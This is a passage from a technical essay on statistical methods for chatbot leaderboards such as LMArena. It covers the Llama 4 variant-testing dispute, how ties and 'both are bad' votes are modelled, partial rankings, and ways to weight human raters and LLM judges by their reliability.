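In March 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published rules that allowed only publicly accessible models on the leaderboard (LMSYS, 2024). Developers could also have unreleased models tested under code names, which led to a dispute in April 2025. Meta had submitted Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which reached second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). When Meta released Llama 4 to the public, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version and changed its rules.

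Later data suggest how much the customisation raised Llama 4 Maverick's rank. In LMArena's example from July 2025, the experimental version came ninth, between a Grok 3 preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026 those two models ranked 158th and 161st, and the public version of Maverick ranked 260th. The comparison is rough because the two lists use different data and may correct for style differently, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about a hundred places.

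Under the current rules, a developer who wants a leaderboard score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Developers may still test several variants in private and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique, objected to this practice. In a passage that Willison quotes, the researchers say they noticed the problem when they submitted their own open-weight model, Aya Expanse, and saw it sampled less often than proprietary models. After they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing multiple variants, an option that only a few seemed to know about.

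Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants inflates the score even when the variants are equally good. Among ten equally good variants, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors above their common true score. Arena used to announce such models after 2,000 votes. With that many votes on each variant, the inflation is about 12 points, which is more than the first model's current lead over the second.

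LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. This is true of the part of the bias that comes from luck. If 18,000 new votes join the original 2,000, the expected bias falls from 12 points to about 1.2. LMArena also promised to state publicly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. Since September 2025, it has labelled the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the public release.

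New votes don't remove the advantage of testing many variants when the variants really differ. If one of ten variants pleases Arena's visitors more because it is chattier or more flattering, new visitors will prefer it too. The developer who tests the most variants has the best chance of finding one like this. To help developers improve their models, Arena also shares the conversations from private tests, which developers can use for training. Arena has a commercial interest here too, since it sells evaluations to AI developers and other customers.

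According to Dominguez-Olmedo's *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025), Arena considers access to its data a benefit because it helps developers build models that millions of people prefer. He proposes that Arena release all its data, so that no developer has more than another. Outsiders could then check the full leaderboard. But every developer could also train more easily for the tastes of Arena's visitors, which would make a high score even weaker evidence of how a model performs for anyone else.

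## Ties, "both bad" votes and partial rankings

Every comparison in the Bradley–Terry formula has a winner, but raters often decline to name one. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7 per cent were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad". Raters also skip pairs, and a rater who sees five responses at once may pick the best two and leave the other three unordered. The formula cannot represent any of these answers, so whoever runs the fit has to convert them into wins, discard them or extend the formula.

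### Dropping ties or splitting them

The usual shortcuts are to delete ties or count each as half a win for each side. Suppose raters compare model A with model C 100 times, and model B with model C 100 times.

| Pair | Wins | Losses | Ties | Gap, ties dropped | Gap, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 30 | 10 | 60 | 1.10 (191 points) | 0.41 (70 points) |
| B against C | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.69 (120 points) | 0.62 (108 points) |

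A scores 70 points above B if ties are dropped, but 37 points below B if they are split. Dropping ties estimates how the models compare when raters see a difference, and A does better on that measure because it rarely loses. Splitting them also counts the 60 times raters saw no difference between A and C.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that Chiang and colleagues split the ties in their Arena fit, counting each as half a win for each model. Splitting makes the textbook standard error too large, because a half-win between equal models matches the predicted average exactly and adds no scatter. If 40 per cent of the verdicts between equal models are ties, the textbook standard error is about 29 per cent too large. The sandwich estimate avoids this problem.

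### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a rater names a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than some threshold $\eta$. With $d = s_i - s_j$ for the gap, the probabilities are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\eta)}}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d+\eta}},$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\eta}-1)\,P(i \text{ wins})\,P(j \text{ wins}).$$

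The threshold has the same units as the gap, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry when $\eta = 0$. At a threshold of 0.41, or 70 points, 20 per cent of verdicts between equal models are ties.

Davidson's version, from 1970, adds a term for the tie to the denominator:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}.$$

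Here $\nu$ is the ratio of the tie probability to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. At $\nu = 0.5$, equally strong models tie 20 per cent of the time. Unlike $\eta$, $\nu$ does not change the odds of winning rather than losing, which remain $e^d$.

Ties become rarer under both formulas as the gap between two models grows, but more slowly under Davidson's. If the parameters are set so that equal models tie 20 per cent of the time, models 400 points apart tie 13 per cent of the time under Davidson and 7 per cent under Rao–Kupper.

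Fitted to the verdicts on A, B and C, the formulas give these gaps in points:

| Treatment of ties | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, same $\eta$ for both pairs | 70 | 152 |
| Davidson, same $\nu$ for both pairs | 112 | 171 |
| Rao–Kupper, separate $\eta$ for each pair | 117 | 109 |
| Davidson, separate $\nu$ for each pair | 191 | 120 |

The order of A and B can be compared between the two formulas, but the sizes of the gaps cannot, because $\eta$ also affects the odds of winning rather than losing. With one shared tie parameter, the fitted tie rate is about a third in each pair, so A's 60 ties count as evidence that A is close to C, and B's 10 as evidence that B is far ahead of C. With a separate parameter for each pair, those parameters account for the difference in ties, and A moves ahead of B. Davidson's formula then gives exactly the same gaps as dropping the ties. Choosing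 how freely the tie parameter may vary therefore amounts to choosing between the shortcuts.

### The factored tie model

Ameli and colleagues look for a compromise between a single tie threshold for all pairs of models and a separate one for each pair. They use 1,374,996 Arena votes from before September 2024 on 129 models, covering 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. Ties make up 20.4 per cent of these votes, although the slides for their 2025 conference talk give the share as over a third. The paper's data exclude "both are bad" votes, which the slides probably count as ties.

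In their factored model, the threshold for a pair is

$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \varphi_j + \varphi_i \cdot g_j.$$

Each model $i$ has a short list of $k$ numbers, $g_i$, which the fit estimates, and a list $\varphi_i$ of fixed numbers, which the researchers choose in advance. If $k = 1$ and all the fixed numbers are 1, the threshold is $g_i + g_j$, so each model has its own tendency to tie. Larger values of $k$ allow more specific patterns, such as two models that tie often with each other but not with other models. With $k = 10$ the fit has 1,290 tie parameters, far fewer than one per pair, and it can predict ties between models that have never been compared. The same idea works with Davidson's formula.

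The framework's other addition concerns relations between competitors. In Thurstone's account, the perceived quality of a model's responses fluctuates around its score. If two models do well and badly on the same prompts, the difference between them fluctuates less, so even a small gap decides most verdicts. Ameli and colleagues therefore replace the gap with

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ii}+\sigma_{jj}-2\sigma_{ij}}},$$

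where $\sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of model $i$'s fluctuations and $\sigma_{ij}$ the covariance with model $j$'s. To avoid estimating 8,385 variances and covariances, they give each model one variance of its own and up to three numbers that describe what it shares with the others.

The extended formula loosens one of Bradley–Terry's restrictions, so it can fit the earlier example in which A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent and A beats C 70 per cent. This fit requires the difference between A and C to have about 2.2 times the variance of the other two differences. Cycles remain impossible because the sign of $z_{ij}$ depends only on the scores. The verdicts determine only the variances of differences, so without further assumptions they cannot show that one model is more erratic than another.

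### How much each addition improved the fit

Ameli and colleagues tested 30 combinations, first on the data used for fitting and then on a held-out 10 per cent. Their main measure is the root-mean-square error in the number of wins, losses or ties per pair, weighted towards pairs that met often. Pairs had 398 votes on average. The held-out errors are about as large as the training errors, which suggests that they held out whole pairs of models rather than a tenth of the votes on each pair.

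| Formula | Parameters | Tie error, training | Tie error, held out | Overall error, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, one threshold | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 52.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, $k = 10$ | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| Rao–Kupper, $k = 10$, with covariance | 1,935 | 22.1 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Rao–Kupper, $k = 20$ | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 53.0 |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 130 | 109.8 | 70.0 | 54.3 |
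| Davidson, $k = 1$ | 258 | 90.1 | 42.7 | 37.8 |
| Davidson, $k = 10$ | 1,419 | 25.7 | 31.4 | 34.2 |

The factored tie model helps up to about $k = 10$, where it halves the held-out tie error. At $k = 20$ the model overfits: the training error keeps falling, but the held-out error returns to where it started. Ameli and colleagues recognise this, yet their featured ranking uses $k = 20$. They also claim to reduce prediction errors by "two orders of magnitude", but this refers to each model's total share of wins, losses and ties against all opponents, which is much easier to predict than the result for a single pair.

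Covariance did little to improve prediction. Adding it to the plain Bradley–Terry fit with split ties cut the training error from 29.7 to 17.4 but the held-out error only from 27.4 to 27.1. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted shares, counts every pair equally. On that measure, Davidson with $k = 1$ and no covariance had the best held-out result of all 24 tie formulas. It has only 258 parameters, so it looks like the sensible default, though all these results come from one random split.

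The PyPI page for leaderbot, their open-source package, also lists AIC and BIC, two criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters. The listed values are of little use for comparing models because they depend almost entirely on the number of parameters. The listed AIC equals twice the number of parameters minus twice the average loss per vote, but it should be twice the number of parameters plus twice the total loss over all votes.

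The treatment of ties barely changed the ranking. Kendall's rank correlation was at least 0.96 between any two of the 30 combinations, so any two put at least 98 per cent of model pairs in the same order. The top places were stable, with more movement lower down, and covariance affected the order more than ties did. Ties probably had little effect because Arena's leading models tie about equally often. In the package's example leaderboard, the top twenty all have tie shares between 20 and 25 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. Either shortcut is probably good enough for Arena's ranking.

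Ties depend on the rater and the question as well as on the models, so a threshold estimated from one group of raters or one question shouldn't be applied to another. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people tied 14 to 18 per cent of argument pairs, depending on which quality they were judging, while one LLM judge, Mistral-7B, tied as many as 92 per cent. Prolific, a company that sells human evaluations, found that participants were decisive about the overall winner but prone to ties on trust, ethics and safety.

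### Why "both are bad" is not a tie

A tie means the rater saw no difference worth reporting between the responses, however good or bad they were. "Both are bad" means neither response met the rater's standard. Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only as differences, so they cannot represent whether responses met that standard.

A small extension of the formula makes the difference precise. Suppose the perceived quality of a response is the model's score plus Gumbel noise, the assumption that leads to Bradley–Terry, and the rater votes "both are bad" whenever both responses fall below a standard $c$. With $\theta = e^c$, this gives

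$$P(\text{both bad}) = e^{-(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)/\theta}, \qquad P(i \text{ wins}) = \bigl(1-P(\text{both bad})\bigr)\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

If two equal models get 17 per cent "both are bad" votes and both developers double their model's strength, the share falls to 2.9 per cent, but the other votes still divide evenly, so the rating gap doesn't show the improvement. Under this formula, deleting the "both are bad" votes leaves the gap unchanged, whereas splitting them like ties shrinks it. A model that wins 75 per cent of the other votes leads by 191 points, but if 17 per cent of all votes are "both are bad" and are split evenly, its lead drops to 153.

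"Both are bad" votes still don't give a reliable absolute score for each model. If two equal models get 17 per cent such votes, each fails 41 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but only 17 per cent if they fail on exactly the same prompts. Some visitors will also pick the less bad response instead of rejecting both.

The standard for a "both are bad" vote can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in these votes, tests how much of the rise could be due to changes in prompts, models and the interface, and attributes the rest to the raters. Rising expectations are a plausible explanation, but any unmeasured change in the prompts would also be attributed to the raters.

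### Keeping the absolute level

Collecting "both good" and "both bad" votes does not help if the fit discards the difference between them. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, gathered over 120,000 verdicts from more than 1,900 listeners on seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. For each pair of recordings, listeners chose one, "both good" or "both bad". The site then locked this verdict and asked for the same choice on six qualities, such as intelligibility and expressiveness, so that the detailed questions could not influence the first answer. However, the published leaderboard is an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking whose seven scores average exactly 1,000, so a reader can't tell from it whether listeners found most recordings good or most of them bad.

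The most direct remedy is to ask the rater, after the comparison, whether each response is acceptable. This gives every model a pass rate to print next to its score, and 1,000 answers about a model are enough to estimate its rate to within about 3 percentage points. The extra question takes the rater time, and the pass rate depends on how strict the raters are, whereas differences in strictness cancel out in a comparison. If several raters judge the same responses, the fit can estimate each rater's strictness, but it cannot correct for all the raters becoming stricter at once.

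The acceptability question should be asked in addition to the comparison, not instead of it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an LLM judge tied 66.5 per cent of pairs when it scored the responses separately, but 3.9 per cent when it compared them directly. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the study's reference measure preferred one response, direct comparison named a winner 97.9 per cent of the time and was 78.5 per cent accurate. Most of the ties therefore came from the coarse scale, and a yes-or-no question is even coarser.

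Another option is to include a fixed reference response for each prompt, such as one that specialists consider just good enough. If this reference has a score of zero, a model's score is its log-odds of beating a barely acceptable response. Raters only compare responses, so their severity cancels out again. But someone has to write and check the references, and the zero point depends on their judgement. The method also becomes imprecise when the models are far better than the reference. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the gap between a model and the reference is 11 points if the model wins half of them and 55 points if it wins 99 per cent.

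For a leaderboard with thousands of votes per model, it is probably better to ask the acceptability question on a random tenth of comparisons. A fixed reference makes more sense when raters' standards are likely to drift, or when whether responses are good enough matters more than how they rank, such as when both may be unsafe.

### Ranking three or more responses

A rater who orders several responses at once gives more information than a single comparison. The standard extension is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on, each time with probability proportional to strength. If $\gamma_{(1)}$ is the strength of the model in first place, $\gamma_{(2)}$ of the one in second, and so on to $k$, the probability of the ranking is

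$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{\gamma_{(j)}}{\gamma_{(j)}+\gamma_{(j+1)}+\dots+\gamma_{(k)}}.$$

Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry when a rater ranks only two responses. For three models with strengths 2.10, 0.86 and 0.55, the probability that a rater ranks them in that order is 2.10/3.51 × 0.86/1.41, or 36 per cent.

If the rater names only the top $s$ places in order, the product stops after $s$ factors:

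$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{s} \frac{\gamma_{(j)}}{\gamma_{(j)}+\gamma_{(j+1)}+\dots+\gamma_{(k)}}.$$

The unranked responses stay in every denominator because they lost to each response the rater ranked, but their order among themselves does not enter the calculation. In the example, the probability that the strongest model comes first is 2.10/3.51, or 60 per cent, regardless of how the others are ordered. Recording the unranked responses as ties would be a mistake, since the rater never compared them with one another.

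When a ranking is broken into pairs for the ordinary fit, intervals that treat the pairs as independent are too narrow. A ranking of ten responses yields 45 pairs, but there are about 3.6 million ways to order ten responses, so a full ranking carries at most 22 bits of information, about as much as 22 independent verdicts between equally strong models.

Plackett–Luce requires that the odds of choosing one response over another not depend on the other responses available, a restriction Fang and colleagues call Luce's choice axiom. Suppose raters are evenly divided between responses A and B, and a near-copy of B joins the list. The formula now gives each response a third of the first places, but half the raters would presumably still choose A, and the other half would divide between B and its copy. This can easily happen when a developer enters several versions of one model. Comparing responses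 only in pairs avoids this problem.

### Missing and skipped verdicts

Missing verdicts do not bias the scores if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the verdict the rater would have given. For example, if a server fault deletes a random tenth of the votes, the scores only become slightly less precise.

A rater who skips a pair because it is hard breaks this condition. Skipping a close pair is in effect an unrecorded tie, and how much it biases the estimated gap depends on how raters decide. Under Davidson's formula there is no bias, because leaving out ties doesn't change the odds of a win against a loss. Under Rao–Kupper, the gap estimated from the remaining verdicts is too large. With a true gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, the stronger model wins 81 per cent of the recorded verdicts, and an ordinary fit puts the gap at 1.43. For a single pair, wins and losses alone are not enough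 to tell which formula is right.

Skipping can also change the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, A led B by 2 on half the prompts and had no lead on the rest, which gave a pooled gap of 0.80, or 139 points. If A's lead is on the hard prompts and raters skip 80 per cent of those, the pooled gap shrinks to 0.26, or 44 points, because fewer of the remaining votes come from prompts where A is better.

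When skipping depends on something recorded, such as the prompt's topic or length, weighting solves the problem. In this example, each remaining verdict on a hard prompt would count five times. Weighting cannot help when raters skip because the responses felt too close, since no recorded information identifies those pairs. The site then needs a "skip" button that asks for a reason, and it should send a random sample of the skipped pairs to other raters who must answer. Verdicts missing because time ran out need the same caution, since hard pairs usually take longer.

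## Raters of unequal reliability

The basic Bradley–Terry fit gives every verdict the same weight, regardless of how long the rater spent on the responses. Several extensions add one parameter for each rater and estimate it together with the models' scores, but they make different assumptions about how unreliable raters behave.

### Flipped verdicts and weak sensitivity

Write $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic curve, so that $p = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that model $i$ beats model $j$. In Crowd-BT, the model that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed for paid online workers, rater $k$ sometimes flips the verdict:

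$$P(k \text{ prefers } i) = \eta_k\,p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p).$$

A careful rater has an $\eta_k$ near 1. At 0.5, a rater's verdicts are equally likely to go either way whatever the scores are, so they have no effect on the fit. A rater with an $\eta_k$ near 0 is malicious or has misread the instructions, and the fit reverses that rater's verdicts and treats them as good evidence.

The other idea is that a bad rater answers honestly but notices less. Give each rater a sensitivity $\gamma_k$ (unrelated to the model strengths $\gamma_i$) that multiplies the gap:

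$$P(k \text{ prefers } i) = \sigma\bigl(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\bigr).$$

A rater with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing, and if everyone has a sensitivity of 1, this is ordinary Bradley–Terry.

The formulas differ most when one model is far better than the other. Suppose two raters both pick the better model 55 per cent of the time at a gap of 1, one because $\gamma = 0.2$ and the other because $\eta = 0.61$. At a gap of 10, the first picks the better model 88 per cent of the time and the second only 61 per cent, because a flip is just as likely on an obvious pair. Very easy pairs are therefore better for catching raters who don't look at the responses than for catching those who look but miss fine differences.

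This matters for "golden questions", test pairs with a known answer that a company hides among the ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to pay raters a bonus for passing them, and concluded that the answers should be close to certain and the questions should look like the ordinary pairs. In their experiments on Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual survey checks that instruct people to give a particular answer.

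### What equal weighting does to the scores

When the gap between two models is 1, a rater with $\gamma = 2$ chooses the better model 88 per cent of the time, and a rater with $\gamma = 0.2$ chooses it 55 per cent of the time. If they give equally many verdicts, the pooled rate is 72 per cent, and an ordinary fit estimates the gap as 0.92.

The loss is small at a true gap of 1 but grows with the gap. At a true gap of 2, the two raters choose the better model 98 and 60 per cent of the time, so the pooled rate is 79 per cent and the apparent gap is only 1.33. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the pooled verdicts give gaps of 0.92 between A and B, 0.92 between B and C, and only 1.33 between A and C, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three.

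The order can also change when raters see different pairs. Suppose A leads C by 1 and B leads C by 0.5. If the careless rater judges every A–C pair and the careful one judges every B–C pair, A appears to lead C by 0.2 and B appears to lead C by 1. B then ranks first, although A is better.

When the fit includes sensitivities, a model's actual wins still equal its predicted wins at the best fit, but both totals weight each comparison by its rater's $\gamma_k$. A verdict's information about the gap is $\gamma_k^2 P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the rater's probability of choosing the better model. In the example this is 0.42 for the careful rater and 0.0099 for the careless one, so one careful verdict provides about as much information as 42 careless ones.

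### How BBQ estimates rater quality

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model a rater who sometimes guesses. With probability $q_r$, rater $r$ follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and otherwise tosses a coin:

$$P(r \text{ prefers } i) = q_r\,p + \frac{1-q_r}{2}.$$

BBQ, short for Bayesian Bradley–Terry with rater quality, gives the same probabilities as Crowd-BT with $\eta = (1+q)/2$, so it covers the upper half of Crowd-BT's range for $\eta$. It ignores a rater who is reliably wrong, whereas Crowd-BT would reverse that rater's verdicts. BBQ adds priors and a better fitting method.

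Nobody knows which verdicts were guesses, so BBQ uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating how likely each verdict is to be a guess and refitting the scores using those estimates. If the guesses were known, one could delete them and fit the remaining verdicts with Zermelo's algorithm.

In the expectation step, the program takes the current scores and rater qualities and computes for each verdict the probability $w$ that the rater was not guessing:

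$$w = \frac{q_r\,p}{q_r\,p + (1-q_r)/2},$$

where $p$ is now the Bradley–Terry probability of the verdict that the rater actually gave. Suppose the scores give one model a 90 per cent chance. If a rater with a quality of 0.8 picks that model, the verdict gets a weight of 0.88, and if the rater picks the other one, 0.44. For a rater with a quality of 0.2, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05.

In the maximization step, the program treats these weights as fractions of a verdict and updates everything else. A rater's new quality is roughly the average weight of that rater's verdicts,

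$$q_r^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum w + \alpha - 1}{n_r+\alpha+\beta-2},$$

where the sum runs over the rater's $n_r$ verdicts and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the prior. Aczel and his co-authors use $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, which amounts to ten imaginary verdicts per rater, nine of them known not to be guesses. A model's new strength is

$$\lambda_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i + a - 1}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j) + b}.$$

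Here $W_i$ is the total weight of model $i$'s wins, $m_{ij}$ is the total weight of its comparisons with model $j$, and $a$ and $b$ come from the prior on strengths. Without the prior terms, this is Zermelo's algorithm with weighted judgements.

The likelihood cannot fall from one round to the next because the logarithm is a concave function. For any $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ln\!\left(q\,p+\frac{1-q}{2}\right) \;\ge\; w\ln\frac{q\,p}{w} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-q}{2(1-w)},$$

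and the two sides are equal when $w$ has the value from the expectation step. Added up over all verdicts, the right-hand side is therefore a lower bound that touches the log-likelihood at the current estimates. The maximization step moves to estimates where the bound is at least as high. Since the log-likelihood never lies below the bound, it must have risen at least as much. Gradient methods have no such guarantee, because too large a step can overshoot.

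With priors, the likelihood multiplied by the prior cannot fall, but the likelihood alone may. Even without priors, the fitting can settle on a local peak instead of the best fit.

### How well BBQ works

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Bayes-BT, which puts a prior on strengths but does not model rater quality, and with Google Research's implementation of Crowd-BT. HUMAINE and MT-Bench contain comparisons of language models. The other datasets cover image-compression methods and other image generators. Aczel and colleagues collected one of these, IHQ, themselves. Fifty of its raters had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, and 62 had not been screened.

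The bootstrap for each dataset resampled whole raters instead of single verdicts, 10,000 times (1,000 for HUMAINE). The last three columns show how often each method ranked the same competitor first as a reference ranking did.

| Dataset | Verdicts | Raters | Competitors | Crowd-BT | Bayes-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 105,220 | 1,977 | 27 | 82.7% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 65 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
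| WD | 16,659 | 5 | 30 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| HiFiC | 5,220 | 20 | 9 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| ConHa | 1,531 | 40 | 8 | 66.6% | 57.3% | 77.1% |
| IHQ, all raters | 4,074 | 112 | 28 | 85.5% | 75.3% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened | 2,012 | 50 | 28 | 97.2% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| IHQ, unscreened | 2,062 | 62 | 28 | 32.4% | 23.6% | 61.4% |

BBQ helps most where raters vary most in reliability. A single BBQ fit takes a few seconds, compared with about 15 minutes for Crowd-BT on HUMAINE.

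I would not read too much into the gap on IHQ, though, for a reason that sits in the paper's own appendix.

With a much stronger prior, Bayes-BT also puts the right method first in at least 99.5 per cent of resamples on the full IHQ data, without estimating rater quality. However, the rest of the order then agrees slightly less with the reference. On ConHa, a stronger prior raises Bayes-BT only to about 73 per cent, so some of BBQ's lead there remains.

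The methods hardly differ below first place. On the full IHQ data, Kendall's rank correlation with the reference is 0.9211 for BBQ and 0.9205 for Bayes-BT, a difference of about a tenth of one pair out of 378. On the screened raters, BBQ comes last of the three by a similarly small margin. Only HUMAINE and IHQ have an outside reference ranking. For the other four datasets, the reference is the ranking from the full data, so resampling measures stability rather than correctness.

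Aczel and colleagues also report that raters with a higher estimated quality agree more with the final ranking (correlation 0.72 among unscreened raters). This is close to circular, because BBQ estimates quality from agreement with that ranking. The paper discloses that two of the three researchers, Aczel and Theis, worked for Mabyduck, which sells rankings and rater-quality evaluation of this kind, and that Mabyduck paid for the IHQ study.

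### Panels of LLM judges

LLM judges vary in how small a difference they can detect, but they rarely answer at random or out of malice. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the sensitivity formula, $\sigma(\gamma_k \cdot \text{gap})$, and derives confidence intervals for the scores, the gaps and the sensitivities.

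In their simulations, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true score about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals from an ordinary fit contained it less often, and adding data lowered the rate further. Because an ordinary fit weights all raters equally, it converges to the wrong value, such as 0.92 instead of 1 in the earlier example, and extra verdicts only narrow the interval around that value.

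The evidence for weighting judges is good but less clear-cut on real data. Ten LLM judges compared responses from 20 models in early Chatbot Arena conversations. The weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted ranking. Xu and colleagues point out that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people would have put it at the time. But GPT-4 was tied with the runner-up, Claude-v1, since they scored 0.728 and 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21.

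They also take the weighted fit's narrower intervals, which average 0.264 wide against 0.278 for the unweighted fit, as a sign that it gets more information from each comparison. But the two fits use different scales. The weighted scores span 1.31 and the unweighted scores 1.93, so relative to the spread of the scores, the weighted intervals are about 40 per cent wider. These relatively wider intervals may reflect the uncertainty more accurately, since the weighted fit also has to estimate the sensitivities.

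In another test, Xu and colleagues combined two judges they considered good with six they considered weaker. The two good judges received the highest sensitivities, 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and 2.91 for Moonshot v1. Qwen3-235B, one of the other six, was close behind at 2.84, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was lowest at 0.05. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference was itself a weighted fit to the full data, which favours the weighted method.

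Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the probabilities that an LLM judge can state as well as its choice of winner. They show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, which cancels any preference for the first or second position. The fit then treats a probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of a win. With several judges and no further parameters, this is the same as averaging the judges' probabilities. Their method, BT-sigma, divides the gap between the two outputs' scores by a separate number for each judge, which is the reciprocal of that judge's sensitivity.

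BT-sigma reportedly beat averaging on standard datasets of machine-written text, including one with 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. It also beat temperature scaling, which uses human labels to correct each judge's overconfidence. One number per judge was often enough, even when the judges rated several qualities such as coherence.

### Measuring reliability without correct answers

These fits all measure agreement among raters, because they use no independent record of which response is better. They estimate a rater's sensitivity from how closely the rater's verdicts follow the scores, and the scores come mostly from the other raters.

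Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the verdicts determine the scores and sensitivities except for a shift in the scores and a common scale. The scale is undetermined because doubling every gap and halving every sensitivity leaves all probabilities unchanged. They fix the scale by setting the geometric mean of the sensitivities to 1, so the size of the gaps depends on which judges are on the panel. Removing the judge that was almost guessing from the panel of eight above would make every gap 55 per cent larger, even though no preference had changed. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one only for a judge with a sensitivity of 1.

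The proof also requires at least two models to differ in quality. If all models are equally good, every rater picks each side half the time, regardless of sensitivity.

In Crowd-BT, the verdicts alone cannot determine the direction of the ranking, because reversing it and replacing every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ leaves their probability unchanged. The same verdicts could come from good raters or from raters who usually invert the opposite ranking. Chen and colleagues deal with this by starting the fit with every rater at $\eta_k = 1$, on the assumption that most raters are good. If that seems unsafe, they suggest starting from each rater's record on a few pairs with known answers.

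Internal consistency cannot replace known answers either, because a judge who always preferred the longer response would produce no cycles. Still, Qian and colleagues found that the judges with higher estimated reliability had fewer cycles among their verdicts, and a judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

Estimating a rater's sensitivity also requires many verdicts from that rater. If a rater has a true sensitivity of 1 and gives 36 verdicts on pairs with a known gap of 1, the 95 per cent interval for the sensitivity runs from about 0.3 to 1.7. The early Chatbot Arena data contain fewer than three votes per visitor, so weights for individual visitors would be mostly noise. Chen and colleagues propose choosing the rater and the pair together, using pairs with a fairly certain winner to test raters and then asking about the uncertain pairs.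 They report reaching 90 per cent of the best accuracy at 3 per cent of the labelling cost. Decision time may also indicate how careful a rater is, without depending on agreement.

### Shared bias and minority views

Suppose A's responses are more accurate than B's, but B's are better formatted. Seven raters go by formatting and prefer B 88 per cent of the time. The other three check the facts and prefer A 88 per cent of the time. An ordinary fit gives B a 65 per cent chance of beating A, a lead of 109 points.

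Estimating reliability makes this worse. The sensitivity formula, with negative values ruled out, gives the three fact-checkers a sensitivity of zero, and BBQ gives them a quality near zero. With either method, B's lead grows to the one the other seven raters give it, an 88 per cent win rate or about 347 points. Crowd-BT goes further by treating the three as if they reverse their verdicts, so it counts their votes for A as votes for B.

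Correlated errors are a serious risk with LLM judges, because models from one developer may share training data and preferences. The two judges with the highest sensitivities in Xu and colleagues' mixed panel both come from Moonshot AI, so some of their apparent sensitivity may be agreement with each other. Correlated errors also make the intervals too narrow. Nine identical copies of one judge would produce intervals a third as wide as that judge alone, while adding no information. Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work and recommend panels drawn from several model families.

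Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, try to keep the minority view visible. They give judge $k$ a separate score for each model $i$ and split it into two parts:

$$S_{ki} = \gamma_k\,\mu_i + U_k \cdot V_i.$$

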